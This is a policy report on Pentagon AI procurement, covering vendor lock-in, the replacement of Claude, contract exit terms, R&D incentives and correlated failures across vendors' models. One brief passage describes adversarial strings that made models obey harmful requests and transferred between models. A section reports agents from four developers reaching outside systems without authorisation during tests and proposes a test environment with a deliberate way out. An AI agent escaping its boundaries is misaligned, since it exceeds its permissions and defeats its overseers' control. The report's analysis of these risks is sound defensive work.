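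The Pentagon's purchase of cloud computing is the closest modern parallel to its purchase of AI. In 2018 it invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which would have given one company up to $10 billion of work over ten years. Officials argued that several clouds would be harder to connect and that holding a competition for every order would cause delays. Microsoft won in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 without having moved onto the new cloud.

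Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), is a multiple-award contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all won places on it in December 2022. Administering four suppliers costs more than administering one, but losing a winner-take-all contract of this size had given Amazon a strong reason to sue, and the lawsuit contributed to years of delay for the Pentagon.

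It is hard to establish how much the four have competed since then. The Pentagon had placed roughly $1 billion of orders by the second half of 2024, but that total does not show how many orders attracted more than one serious bid. An office whose software already runs on Amazon's cloud would have to rebuild some of it to take advantage of a lower price from Microsoft. Competition is therefore probably strongest for new systems and weak for existing ones. To judge the contract, Congress would need to know how many bids each order received and how often existing systems moved to another cloud.

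The Pentagon seems to be taking the same approach to AI. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, Rand Waldron of Oracle cites JWCC and a similar intelligence contract as blueprints for buying AI. He says officials are asking cloud companies to make their services easier to connect, because a department that goes "all in" on one model may need to go all in on another six months later. Oracle would gain from this because it sells cloud services and has no leading model of its own.

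### Where the costs arise with AI

The learning curve hardly matters for the models themselves, because a developer trains a model once and another copy costs very little. Answering requests uses chips and electricity, but about the same amount whether the agency uses one developer or two. By splitting its requests, the agency loses at most a volume discount.

The buyer bears most of the extra cost, because it must approve, connect and test each model and train staff to use it. In remarks quoted by Defense One, Michael said he could not simply turn on a few other models after the break with Anthropic, because integrating with classified systems takes so much work. The buyer's costs are nearly the same whether a model does a tenth of the work or half of it. The buyer must also keep retesting each model for as long as its developer keeps changing it.

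Both Tomahawk factories built the same missile, but a second AI developer supplies a different product. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, respond differently to the same prompt (the written instructions a user or program gives a model). The air force office with the maintenance records may have learned that one model leaves out part numbers unless the prompt includes the instruction twice. Another model may include them but put the dates in a format that the office's database rejects. Staff can copy hundreds of prompts to the new model in a minute, but checking and rewriting them may take months. Agents take even more work to move, because an error in one step affects every later step.

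Engines are a better comparison because the Air Force had later F-16s built with an engine bay that could take either company's engine. An agency can similarly send all its requests through one piece of software that translates them for several models. Programmers then have little to change when a new model arrives, although someone must still test how it behaves.

A spare model is worth paying for if the agency is likely enough to need it. Suppose an agency spends $3 million to approve and connect a second model and $2 million a year to keep it tested, an average of $2.6 million a year over five years. Suppose also that losing the first model costs $5 million a month, and that the disruption lasts six months without a spare but one month with it. The spare then saves $25 million each time the first model is lost, so it is worth having if the annual chance of that is above about 10%. If competition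 also saves $1 million a year on price, the threshold drops to about 6%. An office that uses AI only to polish emails would lose far less from an interruption and probably shouldn't pay for a spare.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the spare model works. If nobody uses it, its prompts may be out of date, its accounts may have expired, and staff may have forgotten how to run it. Sending it a tenth of the real work would keep it usable. With AI, this adds little to the fixed costs that the agency has already paid, whereas keeping a missile factory open this way would be expensive.

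### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had no working replacement for Claude when it decided to stop using it over Anthropic's limits on use. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave the department six months, until late August, to remove Claude. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved. According to Vincent, Michael also said that all the work in Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier and that the department would finish by the end of September.

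The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprinted BBC report, gives a different account of the final months. Several former officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. They said it was embedded in Maven, where analysts fed data from satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

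These accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven. The main Maven workflows may have moved while some commands kept an older version running, or the sources' knowledge may have been out of date. Michael had a reason to present the change as easy, and several of the sources were anonymous. His 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what he counted. If he counted workloads, a tool that drafts memos may count the same as one that helps choose targets, and the remaining 10% may contain the hardest cases.

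MyJoyOnline found no clear reason for the missed deadline. It may have been missed partly because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set it, which was a bad time to take a tool away from intelligence analysts. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, blamed how deeply the tool was integrated and told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

Users' opinions of the replacements differ. Michael gave favourable reports from Maven, but a former senior official recalled concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI when Hegseth first gave the order, though OpenAI's tools had spread in some military departments by October. Two officials discussed GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. One told Vincent that he or she now refuses to look at staff work that has not been through AI at least once, while the other, who pays for Claude at home, warned against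 overselling the department's progress. GenAI.mil never offered Claude, so their remarks are evidence about the portal more than about the migration.

As of late November, the department's statement of 5 October is the latest official one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also quotes a spokesperson confirming the end of use, but nobody outside the government appears to have verified it. Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to leave a deeply embedded model in a hurry, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published what the migration cost or how the new models' error rates compare with Claude's.

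Even after replacing the model, the Pentagon still depends on Palantir, which owns Maven and licenses it to the Army. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, argues that renting such a system gives the military less reason to build its own technical knowledge. The Pentagon can now choose among several models inside Maven, but replacing Maven itself would probably take longer than replacing Claude did.

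### Contract terms that make leaving cheaper

A buyer can reduce switching costs before it signs a contract, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has told civilian agencies to do so under two presidents. The memorandum *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) required agencies to take steps against vendor lock-in and to consider whether systems from different suppliers would work together. President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it in April 2025 but kept the aim.

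Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum better known as M-25-22, requires agencies to write protections against lock-in into their AI contracts where they apply. Agencies can choose among several, including

- the right to move data and models to another supplier in a usable form;
- a duty on the vendor to pass on what it has learned about running the system;
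- government rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract;
- clear licences and prices.

Contracts must also permanently bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data, or on the outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Otherwise an incumbent could use one agency's records to improve its product and gain an advantage over later bidders. When an agency decides not to renew a contract, it should immediately agree with the vendor on file formats, when access will end and how to transfer the data.

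Vought also suggests favouring bidders who do not use minimum spending requirements, exclusive discounts or bundles that push an agency to buy everything from one company. This matters for offers like the dollar-a-year deals of 2025, which save an agency money if it can leave when the price goes up but can become expensive if it has built its daily work around the model by then.

These terms help an agency move its data more than they help it keep a model's behaviour. An agency can take its documents and prompts to a new supplier, but it usually can't take a customised version of a proprietary model, because the developer won't release the parameters. Government rights to "models produced in performance" may therefore be of little use unless the vendor started from an open-weight model. The agency's own test cases could be more useful. Since vendors should not see those cases, the agency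 can use them to test the next model on its first day.

The memorandum's biggest gap is that it does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system. Its predecessor excluded them too, so Claude's most sensitive uses were outside both. Congress partly addressed this in the 2026 defence act, which requires the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on data rights, reliance on proprietary information and connections between different vendors' systems. But as Toh notes, the agencies do not have to use those terms.

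OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), one of two later measures on civilian contracts, is mainly about ideological neutrality. It asks agencies to amend existing language-model contracts before extending them, which is a good time for contracting officers to add exit terms too. The measure expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The GSA published two drafts of its clause on language models in 2026. The March draft called for "open and standard" data formats and interfaces, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. It would also have banned all foreign AI systems and components (Holland & Knight, 2026), leaving agencies with fewer alternatives. After industry objected, the GSA moved towards judging foreign ownership by risk. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract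 Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft also capped what a contractor could owe for decommissioning a system. A cap makes bidding less risky for small firms, but it can leave the agency paying more of the cost of switching suppliers.

According to Alston & Bird, the revised draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model, and seven days' notice of a change that made a model's performance or safeguards materially worse. The 30 days give an agency time to test the new model, but an integrator who finds a better model must wait a month to use it, in a market where Michael thinks the leader may change every week. An agency could shorten the wait by approving two or three models in advance and letting the integrator switch among them.

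Contractors also objected to passing the clause's duties down to the developers of open-weight models. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called these obligations unworkable. A firm can download an open-weight model without ever dealing with its developer, so there may be nobody to sign the terms. If the rule discourages integrators from offering such models, agencies will lose the alternative they could most easily run themselves.

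For classified work, the largest saving would probably come from not repeating the same approval in every agency. Trump's June memorandum told defence, intelligence and energy officials to start joint exchanges of data and models, accessible from several separate secure networks. If the White House also gets agencies to accept one another's approvals, they could share the fixed cost of a second model. For example, if ten agencies each paid $3 million to approve the same model, they would spend $30 million. If they shared one $3 million approval and each spent $500,000 on local checks, they would spend $8 million.

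Agencies could also rehearse a switch. Once a year, an office could move one real task to its second supplier for a week, record how long the move took and what went wrong, and then move it back. The Pentagon learned during a war how long it needed to switch suppliers. A rehearsal would give an agency a rough figure before it negotiates its next renewal, when the vendor is probably estimating how hard it would be for the agency to leave.

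## How far government purchases change private research

Paying to keep a second supplier would be easier to justify if the money also led to new inventions. A government order might lead a firm to do more research by bringing in revenue, promising a first customer for a product that does not exist yet, showing investors that there is demand, or posing a problem that no private customer would pay to solve. Economists have good evidence that public money can increase private research, but much less evidence that dividing the money among more firms increases research further.

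### What public research money adds

Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war*, found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research, rather than replacing money that firms would have spent anyway. Productivity also rose. They used data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow, which would make the funding look more effective than it is, so the economists used predicted changes in defence research spending, which presumably depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. The estimate covers the total amount of public money, so it cannot show whether ten contractors would have done more with it than one.

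In *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) studied the effect of contracts by matching $5.9 trillion of US federal purchases to 4,520 listed companies between 1980 and 2015. They identified cause and effect partly by using windfalls in agencies' budgets and the cuts at the end of the Cold War. An extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend another $4.7 million of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3% more papers, and it employed 10% more renowned scientists, but it did not obtain more patents.

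Belenzon and Cioaca think companies spend this money because they hope to get a production contract without further competition. The companies in their data received an average of $93 million a year in production and service contracts, about five times what they received for research. In 2020 NASA split about $1 billion among three companies to start work on a lunar lander, and in 2021 it chose SpaceX alone to continue. Blue Origin, one of the two companies dropped, offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs if NASA would let it rejoin the program.

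This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep several suppliers throughout, because each firm can expect a smaller share of production work when more firms are promised it. Belenzon and Cioaca also found that the effect weakened as agencies separated research contracts from production contracts and held more competitions. The reforms they discuss include the 1994 law that favours multiple-award contracts. However, federal records do not show which companies expected a guaranteed order, so Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer the mechanism from where the effect was strongest. Other changes over those decades could also have weakened the effect.

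Competition at the start can still attract private money. Belenzon and Cioaca cite Frank Lichtenberg's 1988 study of 169 American contractors, in which each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts brought 54 cents of company-funded research. Lichtenberg's explanation was that the winners could expect much larger contracts later without having to compete for them. That suggests an agency could hold a competition for the prototype and then guarantee the winner the production order, as the Pentagon can do with its "other transactions". The agency would get more research this way but may again depend on one supplier.

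The published version of the paper, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025), narrows the result to large companies that both do research and make the product. It also uses a smaller set of contracts, worth $4.2 trillion, so its effect sizes may differ from those above.

### Small awards to small firms

The best causal evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, for which 11 federal agencies reserve part of their outside research budgets. Firms with fewer than 500 employees apply for a small first award, and the winners can apply for a larger one. Officials rank the applicants, and the available budget determines how many win. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, so comparing them is close to a randomised experiment.

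*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied this method to energy research grants. A first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). Her later report for the Department of Energy, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. A first award of up to $150,000 increased a firm's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250% and its revenue by 15%.

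The grants helped young firms most, and their effect on patents shrank by about 20% with each award a firm had already won. The second award, worth up to $1 million, achieved far less per dollar. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for the second award, and that firms with venture capital were especially unlikely to apply. Rules against changing business strategy or being more than half owned by investors probably deterred them.

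In 2018, the US Air Force introduced open SBIR competitions, which let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Its conventional competitions asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared winners and losers among 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had not won an SBIR award before.

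| Effect of winning on a firm's chance of | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| A later defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital | About +12 points | No effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| More SBIR awards | No effect | Higher, but weakly significant |

The open awards did better although they were worth only about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for conventional ones. The estimates are imprecise, and the researchers advise caution about the size of the effect on defence contracts. To check whether open competitions had simply attracted better firms, they looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one. Winning the open award still raised these firms' chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional competitions with looser descriptions also led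 to more patents than those with tight ones.

The money alone can hardly explain such large effects. Half of the applicants had five employees or fewer, but even for a firm of five engineers, $50,000 would cover pay for perhaps a month. Howell and colleagues suggest that winners could show investors that a very large customer was interested, and could hope for a second award, which averaged about $830,000, and then bigger contracts. Anduril, now a large maker of military drones and software, got its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023.

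The energy programme works differently because the Energy Department does not later buy the technology. The cash seems to have helped firms by letting them do the work. Howell found that winning an award probably did not help by certifying their quality to investors. So a government can help a small firm by paying for early research or by being a credible future customer, but there is less reason to think that its endorsement alone is enough.

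The results for conventional awards count against the idea that governments should pose problems that nobody else poses. A firm may solve a real maintenance problem without getting a patent or attracting an investor, so those measures could miss some successes. But conventional awards also did not make further military contracts more likely, and Howell and colleagues point out that the military cannot use the technology without one.

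### Whether more suppliers means more research

None of these studies compares buying from two firms with buying from eight in otherwise similar purchases. The SBIR studies come closest, because a firm just above the cutoff is the last one the government funded. They estimate how one more award affects the firm that receives it, but not how it affects the other winners' effort.

Howell and colleagues checked whether the effects of winning varied with the number of applicants or winners, and found only small and insignificant differences. This is mildly reassuring about adding suppliers, but many of the open winners were working on unrelated technologies and so were not rivals for the same order, as three AI developers competing to summarise the same maintenance records would be.

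| Study | Comparison | What it shows about the number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Van Reenen and colleagues | Larger and smaller changes in public research money | Nothing directly |
| Belenzon and Cioaca | Companies with more and less research contract money | The effect weakened as production contracts became more competitive |
| Howell | Energy firms just above and below the cutoff | One more award helps the firm that gets it |
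| Howell and colleagues | Air Force applicants just above and below the cutoff | The same for open awards, whatever the number of winners |

On this evidence, which firms a government chooses and how it describes the problem matter more than how many firms it hires. Howell similarly concludes in her NBER summary that programme design appears to matter more than the amount of money. She also warns that SBIR awards seem to displace private investment among larger firms that win many of them. Belenzon and Cioaca found the opposite for large listed companies, perhaps because those companies can expect big production orders, while a firm that depends on small research awards can expect only more small awards.

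### What a Pentagon contract is worth to a frontier developer

Most of this research concerns firms for which the government is a major customer or an important early source of money. OpenAI's Pentagon award, by contrast, is small relative to its revenue. *The Business Times* reported in August 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. Even if the department spent the award's full $200 million ceiling in one year, that would be at most 0.5% of this revenue, and the $2 million it committed at signing is at most 0.005%.

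Wider use would not make much difference. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI $20 a month for each of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by July, OpenAI would receive about $408 million a year, or 1% of its revenue. If the ratio in the working paper by Belenzon and Cioaca applied to the full $200 million, OpenAI would spend an extra $94 million of its own on research. That would pay for a lot of work on one problem but barely affect the company's overall direction.

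The other routes also look weak for the largest developers. They already have plenty of customers, and their investors do not need a Pentagon contract as evidence of demand. Anthropic held its record share sale in November 2026 while the Pentagon was still excluding it.

Losing the government's approval could cost far more than a contract brings in. The revenue that Anthropic told the California court it could lose in 2026 was more than ten times the ceiling on its Pentagon award. A defence contractor that has to keep a model out of its military work may find it simpler to drop the model everywhere, and other cautious customers may follow. But Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge when it gave this estimate, and part of the estimate concerned threats with no legal basis. No one seems to have independently measured how much winning or losing a Pentagon contract changes what other customers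 buy.

Even a powerful threat of exclusion provides no money for research on hard problems. It may also discourage firms from building anything specifically for the government, since they could lose the investment in a dispute.

Small developers have much more to gain from the contract itself. For a firm with $10 million in revenue, a $2 million prototype agreement equals a fifth of that revenue. It may also be the firm's first proof that a demanding customer will use its product. If a department wants its purchases to cause research that would not otherwise happen, it should probably direct more of its development money to small firms, provided they can get access to its networks.

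### Whether AI firms want to sell to defence

A department can widen its choice of suppliers only if more firms are willing to sell to it. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. Bowne, a military lawyer, expected contract law to be one of the main obstacles.

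Bowne concluded that commercial AI firms see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite how it buys. They prefer contracts that are negotiable, awarded promptly, and flexible enough to let the product change as the work proceeds. Fixed requirements and rules unknown in the commercial market put them off. He recommends using "other transactions" more, as the Pentagon did in 2025. His findings fit the Air Force's better results with open competitions, although he asked firms what they preferred and did not measure what they later invented.

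The thesis dates from February 2023, before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so it cannot show how firms have felt since. A firm that used to worry mainly about paperwork may now also worry that a disagreement over a usage policy could drive away other customers. Firms without a usage policy may be more willing to sell, since the Pentagon needs replacements. Repeating Bowne's survey would help show which reaction is more common.

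### Promising to buy safety tools that do not exist yet

Ordinary customers may pay too little for some safety research because much of the benefit goes to other people. A government could respond with an advance purchase commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it and it passes a stated test. Five governments and the Gates Foundation launched one with $1.5 billion in 2009, to raise the price manufacturers would receive for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Those vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so the example is more relevant to persuading companies to build factories than to persuading them to start research.

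A suitable AI product might be a tool for checking models on isolated military networks. Let C be the cost of trying to develop it, p the chance of success, V the profit from private sales and P the profit from the government's promised order. A firm that doesn't mind risk will try if

p × (P + V) > C

Suppose a research attempt costs $20 million and has a 25% chance of success, and success would bring in $30 million in profit from private customers before subtracting that cost. The expected profit from private customers is $7.5 million, which is less than the cost of the attempt, so no firm tries. A promised government order worth another $50 million in profit raises the expected total to $20 million, just enough to cover the cost. The government pays nothing if the attempt fails, so the expected cost of the subsidy is $12.5 million.

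The government could also have two teams try different routes and share the order and the private sales if both succeed. It would then have to raise the promised profit to about $61 million to keep both interested. The chance of at least one working tool would rise from 25% to 44%, and the expected cost of the subsidy would rise to about $27 million. A second team is therefore worth having if a working tool is worth more than about $77 million to the government.

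The government could get the same attempts for the same expected cost by paying each team's shortfall in advance. But with a purchase commitment, officials don't have to judge which teams are making a serious effort, as long as they can recognise success. Success is hard to recognise in safety tools, because the official test might reward a tool that finds known faults and misses new ones. The poor results of conventional Air Force competitions also suggest that officials shouldn't describe the product too closely. They should instead specify an outcome, such as finding nine out of ten faults that independent testers have secretly planted in a model, and let each team choose its method.

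Firms may also doubt that the government will keep its promise. A tool might take three years to develop, and in that time officials could change their priorities, Congress could cut the budget, or a new kind of model could make the tool useless. Setting the money aside at the start would protect against budget cuts. The contract could address obsolescence by letting testers update the models they try the tool on, but that would make success less certain and require the government to promise more.

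A small firm may be unable to wait three years for payment, even if the promise is reliable. Howell found that early energy grants had the strongest effects on firms that were short of money, which is a reason to combine a commitment with small payments at the start. The firm would also need access to the models it checks. A department that buys from several developers could require each of them to provide that access and make its purchase of the tool conditional on the tool working with all of their models.

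Large developers, by contrast, may already be building such a tool for themselves, in which case the government would be paying for research that was going to happen anyway. The government could still benefit by requiring the winner to license the tool to competing developers on published terms, since the company might otherwise keep it private.

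## Whether different vendors' systems fail independently

A backup model protects an agency only against failures it does not share with the main model. A cloud outage can stop both at once, and both can make the same mistakes. If both overlook the same kind of crack when summarising maintenance records, using one to check the other won't catch the error.

### The common-cause model

A common-cause failure is one cause that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Safety engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two systems fails on a given task with probability p, and the two share a fraction β of those failures. The shared failures happen with probability βp. Each system also has failures of its own, with probability (1 − β)p, and the model treats these as independent. Both systems then fail with probability

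βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table applies this to two systems that each fail once in 100 tasks.

| β | Chance that both fail | Multiple of the chance under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 |

When β is 0.1, almost all joint failures come from the shared cause. Adding a third system exposed to the same cause only reduces the chance that all of them fail from 0.00108 to 0.00100, while halving β with two systems reduces it to 0.00059. A buyer that already has two vendors may therefore gain more by removing something they have in common than by adding a third.

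Two systems can have a different β for each kind of failure. For example, models hosted in separate clouds may almost never have outages at the same time but still make the same mistakes in their summaries.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their version, adding auditors that share components with the audited system never lowers the chance of missing a fault below the part due to those shared components. They also point out that systems with no components in common may still fail on the same hard cases.

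### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Before language models existed, some software engineers hoped to make programs very reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running every version at once and taking the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether such versions fail independently.

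Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

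The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities also failed together. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot about 180 degrees.

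An average program failed about 700 times, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. The shared fraction of failures, β, was therefore only about 0.02, but even a small shared fraction matters when systems rarely fail.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing, and cited their own project, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method as its advocates had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs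 fail on the same input. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, partly because their claim is narrow. They concluded only that versions of one small program did not fail independently, not that having several versions is useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a vote among three. Voting therefore cut the failure rate to about a seventeenth, a large gain but much smaller than independence would have given.

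*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many wrongly used the circle that passes through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same cases.

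A vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first figure. Without it, that average would have been about 173, so the vote mainly protected against picking that program. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, and a buyer who could identify one of them had little need for a vote. These included every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex, so Codex shared none of these failures with other vendors.

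### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which offered more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

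Models from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, so they don't estimate β. A high rate could mean only that one wrong answer looks attractive.

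More recent work comes closer to measuring β. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, this correlation corresponds to a β of about 0.6, meaning that a second judge would also be wrong on about 60% of the cases the first got wrong.

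The three judges did worse on 300 pairs from a dataset used for safety training. They were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, no better than the average single judge.

For ordinary errors, a second vendor seems to add little that a second model from the first vendor would not. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on two sets of questions. The correlation fell only from 0.53 within a model family to 0.46 between families on one set, and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities, and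 found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other models. A second vendor is still useful in an outage or a dispute.

Other evidence suggests that different models' failures are at least partly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model, though on just 62 tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve mostly older models write programs for 224 problems. When different models wrote the three programs being compared, voting among them achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% when one model wrote all three.

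Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The type of task may explain the difference, since a program can go wrong in many ways but a multiple-choice question allows only a few wrong answers. As models improve, they may also stop making easy mistakes and keep failing on questions that are hard for all of them. Nogueira's group did find that failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program must handle, and rare and difficult cases are where an agency would most want a second opinion.

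Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and some of those problems may have faulty answer keys. A buyer should still count how often all its models fail together instead of inferring it from pairs.

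### Where shared failures come from

Developers train their models on much of the same data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and Meta trained its first Llama model mostly on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A false claim that appears on many of those pages could cause both models to make the same error, although nobody seems to have traced a specific shared error to the archive.

Developers also train models on one another's output. Academic researchers built Vicuna, an open-weight model, by training a Llama model on conversations with ChatGPT. In 2023 researchers led by Andy Zou used Vicuna to find strings of characters that made it obey harmful requests. The strings also often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but much less often on Claude. Zou's team suggested that the strings worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. An intruder could therefore develop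 an attack on a model that anyone can download and use it against one that the government buys.

Shared training methods may also cause different developers' models to make the same errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most developers adjust their models to produce answers that people or other models rate highly, so they may all teach their models to please raters. Hossain and colleagues tried a related method on three small models, and it slightly lowered the correlation between their errors. They trained only briefly and with one random seed, so the result does little to rule out that frontier developers' methods make errors more correlated.

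Shared infrastructure causes the most obvious joint failures. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. An agency that used one as a backup for the other and reached both through the public internet would have lost both at once.

Developers can share evaluators too. The British and American AI institutes both tested a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI in late 2024. If an evaluator has no test for a particular fault, it may miss that fault in every developer's model. No published case seems to show this, but an undetected fault would be hard to document.

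Separately built systems can fail in the same way because of the problem they are solving. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the students shared no code, but several made the same mistakes in geometry, which the researchers did not blame on the specification. Buying from a developer with different data and a different cloud would not remove that kind of failure.

### Agents that reached outside systems

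Disclosures in 2026 revealed that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. An agency that switched from one of these agents to another might still have the same weakness.

The agents may have acquired a similar flaw in training. Developers train them to finish tasks, and an agent may learn to cross a boundary whenever that is the easiest way to finish. If so, changing vendors would help only if some vendors had corrected the flaw better than others. The problem may instead have been in the test environments. An agent can reach an outside system only if someone has left a way out, and companies that build similar test environments may leave similar gaps.

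The incidents also look more alike because of how they came to light. Once one company publishes such an incident, others have a reason to search their own records for similar ones and disclose what they find.

One incident at each of four companies is not enough to estimate β. An estimate would need the number of test runs and the results when different agents faced the same task in the same environment. To collect these data, a buyer could give every vendor's agent the same tasks in a closed environment with a deliberate but harmless way out, then repeat the tasks in a second environment with a different design. If the agents use the way out on the same tasks in both environments, they probably share a weakness, but if they use it only in the first environment, the design of that environment is the more likely cause.

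The incidents are good evidence that the problem affects more than one developer. They also involve harm that a single failure can cause, and adding a second agent doesn't protect against such harm even if the two fail independently. If two agents work on a network and each independently has a 1% chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. To reduce this kind of risk, the agency needs to lower each agent's chance of failing through better training and stronger barriers.

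### Estimating β for an agency's own work

An air force office could have two models summarise 2,000 old maintenance records that each mention one crack. Suppose each model leaves out the crack for 40 records, 12 of which are the same for both models. Nogueira and colleagues compare such an overlap with the number expected by chance, which is the product of the two failure counts divided by the number of tests. Here that is 40 × 40 / 2,000, or 0.8 records.

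Let J be the fraction of tests that both models fail. When p is small, rearranging the common-cause formula gives approximately

β = (J − p²) / (p × (1 − 2p))

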